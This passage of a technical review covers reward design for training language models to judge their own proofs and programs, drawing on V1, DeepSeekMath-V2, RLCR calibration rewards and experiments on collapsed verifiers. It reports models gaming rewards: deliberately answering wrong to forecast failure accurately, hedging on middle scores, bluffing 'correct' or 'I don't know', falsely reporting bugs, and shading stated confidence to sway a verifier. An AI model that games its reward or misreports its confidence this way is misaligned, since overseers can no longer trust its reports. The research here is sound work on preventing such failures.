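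Judges can also break down for reasons unrelated to playing safe. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains a model to grade written proofs, reports that collapse often began with repeated phrases, loops, and abrupt verdicts with little justification, some of which still happened to be right. With a second language model flagging such text, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps. If V1's judge decayed in a similar way, its verdicts would drift towards chance, and it would then lose no reward by giving a middle score.

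### What the authors report about the collapses

The March paper mentions either collapse happening in an actual run only once, in the appendix on V1-PointRL, a comparison system in which the judge rates one program at a time. Singh and colleagues write that, in practice, leaving out the threshold led to a collapse in the model's ability to generate solutions. They repeat this in their slides for ICML 2026 and call both remedies necessary. Neither document gives a curve or a number for a run without the threshold, and neither reports a run without the pairing rule.

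The remark is also odd because a judge that always gives 0.5 shouldn't harm the generator. Every judgment would then earn 0.5, which is the average, so the judge's half of the objective would stop changing the model. The generator would keep learning from the tests as in ordinary training. If generation did collapse, the damage must have come from something else, such as the updates made before the scores settled at 0.5, or a failure other than constant 0.5 scoring.

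The threshold is still reasonable, because it removes the reward for middle scores whatever their cause, and a judge that can do no better than chance still earns 0.5 on average by committing to a high or low score. But the evidence for it is the authors' experience with their own system, and their explanation of why it works is a hypothesis.

### What the training gained

V1-PairRL worked well with both remedies in place. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps on 24,000 programming problems. The main baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with eight programs per problem, while V1-PairRL used four programs and four judgments. The researchers tested the models on CodeContests and two versions of LiveCodeBench, which are collections of competition programming problems. In some tests, the model wrote sixteen programs and then chose one by rating them in pairs, as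 in a tournament.

| V1-PairRL compared with | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL, one program each | +2.9 | +2.7 | +8.7 |
| Plain RL, both choosing from 16 by pairwise rating | +3.6 | +1.9 | +8.9 |
| V1-PointRL, each choosing from 16 in its own way | +6.5 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| Same method with a judge trained on old programs | +5.2 | +4.2 | +6.1 |

The figures are percentage points of problems solved. The last row, from the project page by Singh and colleagues, compares V1-PairRL with a version whose judge trained on programs the model wrote before training began. Updating the judge's examples as the model trains evidently helps.

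The first two rows are surprisingly similar. When both models choose from sixteen programs, V1-PairRL's lead barely changes on two of the test sets and shrinks on the third. (LiveCodeBench v6 has only 131 problems, so the 1.9 points there amount to two or three problems.) The lead should have grown if V1-PairRL had mainly produced a better judge, so most of the benefit may lie in better programs. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) supports this, reporting that training a model to check its own answers raised their accuracy about as much as training it to produce them.

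The comparison with V1-PointRL is harder to interpret because the two systems differ in how they were trained and in how they choose a program. In the slides, Singh and colleagues credit the 7.3-point gain to the pairwise training objective. But the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct also scored 6.7 points higher on CodeContests when it rated programs in pairs instead of one at a time, so some of the gain probably comes from how the program is chosen.

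The abstract of the final conference version by Singh and colleagues also reports training results for mathematics and for tasks without automatic checks, with gains of 3.8 to 10 points over the two baselines when the model chooses among its answers. This still differs from grading proofs, because under the mathematics prompts in the March paper, the judge must rate only the final answer and give no credit for the quality of the method.

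### From programs to proofs

In one respect, the empty-solution loop is a more natural concern for proofs than for programs. V1 produces programs and judgments as separate outputs with separate rewards. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof and the model's judgment of it share one answer and one reward, so rewarding the model for accurately admitting that its proof is bad also reinforces the bad proof. V1's published objective lacks this incentive, and in DeepSeekMath-V2 the proof reward works against it.

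In this setting, a pairing rule would reward self-analysis only when at least one proof in the group is correct. This would be awkward because, if the generator's success rate were 15%, all four proofs in a group would fail 52% of the time, and the generator would get no reward in those groups for reporting that its proofs are wrong. The rule would still be milder than rewarding only the self-analysis of correct proofs, since mixed groups would contain failed proofs to learn from.

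The source of the truth label makes a bigger difference. Tests can miss bugs, but their result doesn't depend on how convincing a program looks. In a proof system, the label comes from a language model. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case, in which a model's own judgments are its only reward. The model answered instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, and judged whether its answer met each one. Its judgments grew more lenient until it approved almost everything. On an independent test with rule-based checks, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

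The harm came from letting training on the reward change the judge. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, the score stayed at 73.8% after 200 steps, and with a stronger outside model it rose to 84.0%. They also stabilized the self-judging model by training it on examples with known labels and on its own clearest recent verdicts, taking several votes on each requirement, and penalizing approval of answers that had failed. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, still far below the score with the outside judge.

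DeepSeek's design is closer to the outside judge, because the generator's reward doesn't update the verifier that grades it. The generator can't make the verifier more lenient, but it can still learn which bad proofs the verifier accepts. Expert grades on a fraction of the proofs might reduce this problem somewhat. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a similar mixture by alternating a verifier that made systematic errors with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly solved the problem when the errors had only stopped progress, but when they had caused training to collapse, it still did so, only slightly more slowly.

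The 0.2 threshold carries over least well, because a middle score can be the right answer for a proof. On DeepSeek's three-step scale, the threshold would reward only an exact match. A middle self-score can also be a hedge that earns more than either extreme, which is impossible for V1's right-or-wrong programs unless the judge is worse than chance. Suppose the verifier will give a proof 1 with a probability of 40%, 0.5 with 20% and 0 with 40%, and the meta-verifier would accept any of the critiques. Under DeepSeek's linear formula, the agreement between the two scores averages 0.6 for a self-score of 0.5, but only 0.5 for a self-score of 1 or 0. The middle score earns the most on average whenever neither extreme has a probability above 50%.

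With the threshold, the same self-score of 0.5 would earn 0.2 and either extreme would earn 0.4. That removes the incentive to hedge, but when the generator can't distinguish a complete proof from a fatally flawed one, its best strategy would be to rate the proof as one or the other.

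## Paying for calibrated confidence: the RLCR reward and the problem of hedging

A generator that can't tell whether its proof is right could state a probability instead of guessing, if an honest probability earned the most reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models with such a reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Their models answered factual questions and mathematics problems with known answers, not proof problems, but the reward is calculated the same way for any proof that a verifier marks only as right or wrong.

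### An honest forecast earns the most

The model gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and states its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = a − (q − a)².

The squared term is called the Brier score. It reduces the reward only slightly when the confidence is close to the outcome, and a lot when the model is confidently wrong.

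| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, the model earns the most reward on average by stating the answer's true chance p of being correct. They also prove that, when the model reports this chance honestly, the answer most likely to be correct earns the most on average.

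The proof takes a few lines. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which is 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². The average is therefore

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the honest report is best. It earns p², which rises with p, so a better answer also earns more. (A finished answer is either right or wrong, so "chance" here means the chance given what the model can work out.)

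A payment with the first property is a proper scoring rule, which V1's linear reward is not.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from how readers use the answers. In its model, each reader has a threshold t and relies on an answer only if the stated confidence is above it. The reader gains 2(1 − t) by relying on a correct answer and loses 2t by relying on a wrong one, so they break even when the chance of a correct answer is t. Averaging over readers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives RLCR's reward. A mathematician who only wants to read nearly certain proofs and one who is happy to repair a doubtful proof could both use the same stated confidence.

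### When a certain failure earns more than an attempt

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its true confidence, but it doesn't always reward the model for trying to answer correctly. Because the model also produces the answer it is forecasting, it can easily make an accurate forecast by answering wrong on purpose and predicting that the answer is wrong.

The logarithmic score, also a proper scoring rule, shows the problem. It adds ln q to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. The added term is negative unless the forecast was perfect. A model that honestly reports q = p earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. The table compares the logarithmic score with RLCR's squared penalty and with twice that penalty.

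| True chance of being correct | Log penalty | Squared penalty | Squared penalty, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.15 | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| 25% | −0.31 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 50% | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Under the log penalty, a model that writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0 earns 0. An honest attempt earns less than 0 unless its chance of success is above about 65%. Below a 27% chance, improving at the task lowers the reward.

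The squared penalty avoids this only if correctness carries enough weight. If a correct answer earns λ instead of 1, an honest model averages λp − p(1 − p). The slope at p = 0 is λ − 1, so when λ is below 1, an answer with a small chance of being correct earns less on average than one with no chance. Damani and colleagues prove that, in general, λ must be at least as large as the biggest possible difference between the penalties for a correct and a wrong answer at the same confidence. For the squared penalty, that difference is at most 1. For the log penalty, it grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0, so no weight is large enough. DeepSeek's weights of 0.76 and 0.24 would meet the condition with a squared penalty.

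Damani and colleagues tested the log penalty on a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and was asked to predict the next draw, but could also give the invalid answer −1. With the log penalty, it learned to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the squared penalty, it was right 34% of the time. The log penalty caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy there was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared penalty.

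Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found the failure on ordinary questions too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
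| Squared penalty, doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the penalty cut the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it stopped attempting questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of its answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. But on the easier BigMath collection, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, even on problems that the model solved only a third of the time.

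Training on the calibration penalty alone is worse still. When Damani and colleagues took a model that already answered HotpotQA questions well and rewarded it only for calibration, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. When they applied the same reward only to the tokens that discussed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, because training no longer reinforced the bad answers. Keeping the self-assessment reward off the tokens of the proof could protect a proof generator in the same way.

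### Results on questions with known answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one, and a third with neither. They trained a separate model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each bin's confidence and its share of correct answers. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

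| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The models became much better calibrated and lost almost no accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar material. On six other test sets, the HotpotQA model's calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone.

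The reward works less well for hard proofs, because p² is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 5% adds only 0.0025 to the average reward, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.0525. This is because, at a given confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. If the model states a confidence of 5%, a correct answer earns only 0.10 more than a wrong one.

At a confidence of 0, the difference disappears. A false confession therefore loses the entire reward for a correct proof, whereas DeepSeek's formula would still give 0.76. This leaves a model that can recognize a good proof with much less incentive to confess falsely. But if a model already reports 0 every time, all its answers earn 0, and GRPO cannot reinforce the correct ones.

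Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation would restore the training signal from a rare success as long as the model states a confidence above zero, but Damani and colleagues left that step out. Another remedy is to give correctness more weight. With λ = 2, a model that honestly reports its probability of success p receives an average reward of p + p², so raising p from 0 to 0.05 increases the average reward by 0.0525.

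Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that RLCR hurt accuracy on hard problems. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR instead of ordinary GRPO, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 28.3% to 24.1% on the 2025 AIME, but rose from 88.0% to 90.2% on the much easier MATH-500. The flat reward near zero would produce this pattern, but each AIME has only 30 problems, so the larger drop amounts to about two problems.

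Ma and colleagues explain the loss differently. In an overconfident model, the answers given with high confidence are also more often correct. Training that lowers average confidence makes those answers less likely, which works against the training for accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes the behavior that maximizes the reward, not how training reaches it. Their method, which rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately, averaged 60.8% over five mathematics test sets, compared with 56.5% for RLCR.

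The loss of accuracy may depend on details of the training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of problems, but their model solved slightly more problems with RLCR than with training on correctness alone (65.3% against 64.2% over eight mathematics sets). With the separate rewards of Ma and colleagues it solved 64.7%, which is no improvement on RLCR.

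### Hedging on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1

Under RLCR, a model can report any number between 0 and 1, while DeepSeek's generator must choose from only three. On the three-value scale, when hedging earns a higher reward depends on how the reward measures agreement.

The proof from the last section has a 40% chance of scoring 1 from the verifier, a 20% chance of scoring 0.5 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. A second proof has a 30% chance of being complete and a 70% chance of being fatally flawed. The table shows the average agreement that each self-score would earn for each proof, ignoring the meta-verifier.

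| How the reward measures agreement | First proof, self-score 0.5 | First proof, self-score 0 | Second proof, self-score 0.5 | Second proof, self-score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, 1 − \|s′ − s\| | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.70** |
| Squared error, 1 − (s′ − s)² | **0.80** | 0.55 | **0.75** | 0.70 |
| Exact match | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0 | **0.70** |

Absolute error, which DeepSeek uses, rewards predicting the median of the scores the verifier might give. Squared error rewards the allowed score closest to their mean, and exact match rewards the most likely score. For the first proof, the median and mean are both 0.5, so absolute and squared error both reward 0.5, even though it is the least likely score. For the second proof, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.3, so absolute error rewards 0 and squared error rewards 0.5.

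So on three levels, switching from absolute to squared error would produce more hedging. The generator would give a middle score to any proof that can only be right or wrong and whose chance of being correct lies between 25% and 75%. The squared rule still rewards honest reports, but a generator whose proof has a 30% chance of being correct can't report 0.3 on this scale. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that when a model must choose from a fixed list of confidence levels, the best choice under a proper scoring rule is one of the two levels on either side of the true chance. The distortion is negligible with levels of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100%, but it can be as large as 0.25 with three levels.

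The coarse scale also affects blanket confession. If 15% of a generator's proofs are correct and it can't tell which, its best self-score under the squared rule is 0 for every proof, including the correct ones. On a fine scale it would report 0.15 each time, which doesn't show whether a particular proof is correct, but the generator wouldn't be falsely confessing that its correct proofs are wrong.

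Even on a finer scale, a generator that is 100% confident its proof has one small gap would report the same mean score, 0.5, as one that gives equal odds to a complete proof and a worthless one. A reader should patch the first proof but check the second from the beginning. One solution would be to ask for a probability for each possible score (0, 0.5 and 1) and penalize the sum of the squared errors. The honest reports would then be 0%, 100%, 0% in the first case and 50%, 0%, 50% in the second. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, so this remains untested in their setting.

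Some evidence suggests that coarse confidence scales lose information in practice. Wang and colleagues ran RLCR with several confidence formats. On mathematics, AUROC was 0.74 when the model could only choose "low", "medium" or "high", 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities in steps of 0.05. Steps of 0.01 brought no further gain. On general reasoning questions, the three-word scale again had the lowest AUROC, although it had the smallest calibration error of the four.

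### Telling honest doubt from uninformative hedging

A single self-score of 0.5 could be an honest report of doubt or a habit. Only scores from many proofs can show which it is. Calibration error is the wrong measure for this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model can reach a calibration error of zero by stating its overall accuracy every time.

Suppose two generators each write 100 proofs, half of them correct. One reports 0.5 for every proof. The other reports 0.8 for 50 proofs, of which 40 are correct, and 0.2 for the rest, of which 10 are correct. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the second has a higher AUROC (0.8 versus 0.5) and a higher average RLCR reward (0.34 versus 0.25). A calibrated generator's average reward is p² plus the variance of its reported confidences, where p is the fraction of its proofs that are correct, so it can raise its reward by learning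 to tell which proofs are correct.

For proofs, the comparison must be among attempts at the same theorem, because a generator that only detects which theorems are hard would get a good AUROC on a mixed set of problems without judging the proofs.

Damani and colleagues found that after training on correctness alone, nearly all of the stated confidence scores fell between 0.9 and 1. After RLCR, the scores covered the whole range, and the share of correct answers followed them closely. The researchers also sampled 16 discussions of the same finished answer and compared them with 16 fresh attempts at the same question. Confidence varied less when the answer was fixed, so it depended at least partly on the particular answer, not just on the question or chance.

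Wang and colleagues are less positive. Before training, the three models they examined gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, including the wrong ones. Low values therefore rarely got a chance to earn more. During RLCR training the calibration error fell while AUROC failed to rise, because the model moved between a few favorite values until the average was right. (In their final tests on mathematics, though, AUROC was 0.82 with RLCR and 0.73 with correctness alone, so the scores did carry more information.)

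To address this, they first trained the model with supervised learning. They had it answer each question 50 times and gave each attempt a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the attempt's result, counted as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. On a question with a success rate of 40%, the target was 0.7 for a correct attempt and 0.2 for a wrong one. The training set had equal numbers of examples for each target. Starting RLCR from this model lowered the calibration error on mathematics from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86.

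A model's stated confidence can also be calibrated and still ignore evidence that the model had in front of it. One way to check is to train a separate classifier on the finished answers and see whether it predicts correctness better than the stated confidence does. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' classifiers did no better than RLCR's own confidence. On mathematics, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. The classifiers used solutions from the model trained on correctness alone, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the solutions contained signs of error that the stated confidence missed. When Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 examples of more careful error analysis, RLCR also reached 0.78.

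### When the forecast can change the verdict

All of this assumes that stating a confidence doesn't change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who stated it explicitly. It could fail in proof training if the verifier read the self-analysis along with the proof. A confident tone might make the verifier more lenient, and admitting a flaw might point it to an error it would otherwise have missed.

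Suppose the verifier would accept a proof 20% of the time if the generator states a confidence of 0, and 60% of the time if it states 1, with the chance rising evenly in between. The only accurate forecast is one third, since the verifier then accepts the proof one third of the time. With the squared penalty alone, however, the best report is 0. Its average penalty is 0.20, compared with 0.22 for the accurate forecast, because reporting 0 lowers the chance of acceptance and makes the verdict easier to predict. Adding RLCR's reward for correctness changes the best report to 1, which gives an average reward of 0.20 instead of 0.11 for the accurate forecast, although the verifier would reject 40% of such proofs.

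*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can fail to deter this kind of manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) finds that if an outcome has two possible values and the forecast has only a limited influence on it, a scoring rule can be chosen that brings the best report arbitrarily close to an accurate one. The paper proves that this is impossible for outcomes with more than two possible values, such as a verifier's score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

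An easier option is to hide the self-analysis from the verifier while it scores the proof. The self-score then can't affect the verifier's score, but the generator can still write proofs in a style whose score is easy to predict.

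## Experiments in which models learned to call everything flawed, or nothing

A calculation can show which verdict earns a model more reward, but training can push the model towards either that verdict or one that earns less. Bottman and Oblomkov observed both outcomes in November 2026, when they trained small models to judge programs and logic problems. Depending on the reward for a confirmed bug, some models stopped reporting bugs, and others began reporting them in programs that had none.

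### A reward that can confirm only one verdict

The programs are short Python functions. Half are correct, and the rest are copies with one small change that introduces a bug. One function computes the nth term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 1)d, and its buggy copy uses n − 2 instead. The model answers "correct" or "buggy", and a "buggy" verdict must include an input on which the function fails. A checker runs the original and the copy on that input. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the original returns 9 and the copy returns 7, which confirms the bug.

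No test can confirm the verdict "correct" in the same way, because a program that passes every test may still fail on some other input. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore give a fixed reward b for "correct", even when the program is buggy. They give a reward r for "buggy" with a working counterexample, and nothing for "buggy" without one. Their hidden tests would expose all the buggy copies, but they leave those tests out of the reward so that every buggy program stands for one that real tests would miss.

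Similarly, a proof verifier can confirm a fault identified in a self-analysis, but it can support a claim that there are no faults only by searching for them and finding none.

The logic task has the same structure. The model gets some facts and rules and must decide whether a statement follows from them. If it says the statement follows, it earns 1 with a valid proof and b without one. If it says the statement doesn't follow, it earns r, as long as it correctly lists everything that does follow from the facts and rules. In a third task, grade-school mathematics, the model can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by saying "I don't know".

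### When reporting a bug earns more than bluffing

Let p be the share of the model's bug reports on buggy programs that include a working counterexample. On a buggy program, the bluff earns b every time and a bug report earns pr on average. GRPO reinforces whichever earns more, so the model should keep reporting bugs honestly when pr > b.

For one of the code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, p was 0.735 before this training and b was 0.3, so the break-even value of r was about 0.41. When Bottman and Oblomkov set r to 0.388, a bug report earned 0.285 on average, slightly less than the bluff. The share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 20 steps.

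This comparison leaves out the correct programs. There, "correct" is the right answer and a bug report earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards "correct". If the model can't easily tell the two kinds of program apart, some of that push carries over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov call the extra pull κ and show that honest reports become more common at a given step only if pr/b is above 1 + κ. (Strictly, p here gives more weight to programs on which the model still wavers.)

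The pull is strong when the model still gives inconsistent verdicts on many correct programs, when correct verdicts on them earn a large reward, and when training on correct programs also changes the verdicts on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated this carry-over from the models' gradients, the directions in which training would move their weights. On a scale where 0 means no carry-over and 1 means the model treats all programs alike, the two code models scored 0.89 and 0.99. These scores put 1 + κ at about 2.1 at the start of training.

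A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. A model that can't tell the programs apart has to give them all the same verdict. If half of them are buggy, "correct" earns b every time and "buggy" earns pr/2 on average, so "buggy" earns more only when pr/b is above 2.

This pull is temporary, because a correct program stops affecting training once the model calls it "correct" every time. So when pr/b is between 1 and 2.1, the code models should first move towards bluffing and then recover.

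### Results in seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov varied the ratio pr/b in seven combinations of task and starting model. They count a run as surviving if the model gives the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items at the end of the run, and as collapsed if it does so on at most 20%. In the mathematics task, the honest verdict means attempting an answer. The table includes only ratios at which every run collapsed or every run survived, and of those, only the ones closest to the threshold.

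| Task and starting model | p before training | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
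| Grade-school mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, so the simple rule works well as a safety condition. It is less exact as a threshold, since some runs with ratios slightly below 1 did not collapse either.

In the mathematics task, the model receives a guaranteed reward for answering "I don't know", so a model that collapses gives that answer regardless of the problem. The penalty for a wrong answer is λ, and the break-even value of λ is 2.34. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the penalty to four times that value, both runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" on at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training.

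At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30 and was still only 1% at step 60, but it rose to 39% by step 100. A developer who had stopped the run at step 60 would have wrongly concluded that the drop was permanent.

### Why checking the evidence matters

The runs that survived below 1 did so because the models got better at proving their verdicts. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov repeated some of the logic runs, replacing the checker with a lottery that gave the honest verdict a reward of r with probability p, whether or not the evidence was valid. The average reward was the same at the start in both setups, but only with the checker did it rise as the models improved.

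At a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts in all four runs with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The four lottery runs ended at 0% or 1%. With the checker, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 while the model was still making enough honest attempts to learn from. Bottman and Oblomkov compared nine such pairs of runs below the threshold, in which five of the runs with the checker survived and all nine lottery runs collapsed.

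Such a recovery isn't guaranteed. For three runs on the harder logic problems at a ratio of 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted before the runs finished that each had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None survived, although they ended with 20% to 47% honest verdicts, compared with nearly zero in the lottery runs.

A collapsed model may still have been able to tell the cases apart. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of the two-level logic model. After a collapse, the same classifier still separated statements that followed from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. A proof generator that gives every proof the same self-score might likewise represent the difference between good and bad proofs.

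### Reporting bugs in correct programs

Raising the reward for confirmed bugs keeps the model reporting honestly on buggy programs, but above some level it makes the model worse at recognizing correct ones. The table shows the shares of buggy and correct programs that the model judges correctly at the end of training, along with their average, which is the model's accuracy when half the programs are buggy.

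| Training | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Coder, pr/b = 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Coder, pr/b = 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| Coder, pr/b = 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Coder, buggy programs only, pr/b = 1.25 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Phi, before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| Phi, pr/b = 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
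| Phi, pr/b = 3 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, the models found far more bugs, but false reports canceled the gain for Phi and outweighed it for the coder.

The model received no reward for calling a correct program "buggy", whereas "correct" earned 0.3. If p had stayed the same, accurate verdicts would have averaged 0.60 over both kinds of program, compared with 0.45 for calling everything buggy and 0.30 for calling everything correct. DeepSeek's formula also gives a higher reward for calling everything flawed than for calling everything correct on problems that the generator usually fails.

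Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the false reports to the same carry-over that causes the early dip, now working in the opposite direction. A large reward for confirmed bugs trains the model to answer "buggy" on the buggy programs, which also makes it more likely to answer "buggy" on the correct ones. They calculated from the gradients before training that this effect would outweigh the opposing effect of training on the correct programs when pr/b exceeded about 2.2. The runs at 2 and 3 fit this prediction, but with one run per model at each ratio, they do not locate the threshold precisely.

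The share of correct programs that the coder called correct fell to a low of 13% by step 30, then partly recovered to 45% at step 100, when training ended. Phi's share fell to a low of 30% by step 40 and partly recovered to 52% at step 100. Longer training might have raised both shares further.

The run on buggy programs alone is the most worrying for proof training, because it needed only a modest reward. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder called 80% of correct programs correct before training, then 42% after 10 steps, 2% after 20 and 0% after 30. The training data contained no correct programs, so nothing corrected the drift towards "buggy". A proof generator working on very hard theorems is in much the same situation, since nearly all of its proofs are wrong and nearly every accurate self-analysis therefore reports an error.

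The effect may be weaker in DeepSeek's design because the generator writes a proof and a critique before it gives a self-score, so the score can depend on the critique. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic and code models start their answers with the verdict, so a small shift in the first word is enough to change it.

The logic task showed almost none of this effect. Even at a ratio of 3, the model recognized 98% of the statements that followed. A valid proof earned 1 in this task, compared with 0.6 for an unproved claim, so the model had a strong incentive to give the right verdict. A developer might get similar protection by increasing the reward when a generator recognizes a correct proof, but this would also strengthen the incentive to claim success.

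Bottman and Oblomkov point to two similar results. In *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to doubt false mathematical statements. The share of true statements that it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%, even though its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true statements and on false ones, improved to 63.75%. In other work, rewarding models for debugging with unit tests alone taught them to find bugs in code that already worked.

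### Paying generously first and cutting the payment later

A developer may want the final reward for confirmed flaws to be low, but starting with a low reward risks a collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest first training with the checker at a ratio above 1 until the model gets better at backing up its verdicts, and then cutting r. The cut is safe once the model's improved success rate, multiplied by the new r, is greater than b.

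They tested this on two-level proofs in the logic task. They trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut r to the value that gave the starting model a ratio of 0.95. By then p had risen from 0.77 to 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. Over the next 100 steps, 89% to 99% of the model's verdicts were honest, without the deep dip seen in runs that started at the lower r. When a lottery replaced the checker for the first 100 steps, p didn't improve, and after the cut the share of honest verdicts fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

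On three-level proofs, the generous phase rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. After the cut, three runs ended with 78% to 82% honest verdicts, compared with 20% to 47% in three runs with the same reward but no generous phase.

Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the schedule on code, where the generous phase could do harm. A ratio of 3 was safe for the logic model but made the code models report bugs in correct programs, and nobody has tested whether lowering the ratio later would undo that. The results suggest that a generous phase for code should use a ratio of about 2 at most. In general, Bottman and Oblomkov advise keeping the ratio clearly above 1 but below the point where false reports begin, and measuring p on the model in question.

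These numbers are unlikely to carry over directly to a large proof generator. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps, and each code result comes from a single run. Bottman and Oblomkov also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would lower the threshold on two-level logic from about 1 to 0.77, but they did not test this.

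In OpenAI's confession training, a model reports on its own answers, whereas the code and logic models also judged items they were given. They could not make a program easier to judge by writing a worse one, and reporting a bug did not mean admitting their own failure. The experiments show how a reward can distort verdicts, but not how a model behaves when it also controls what it is judging.

### The mix of right and wrong examples

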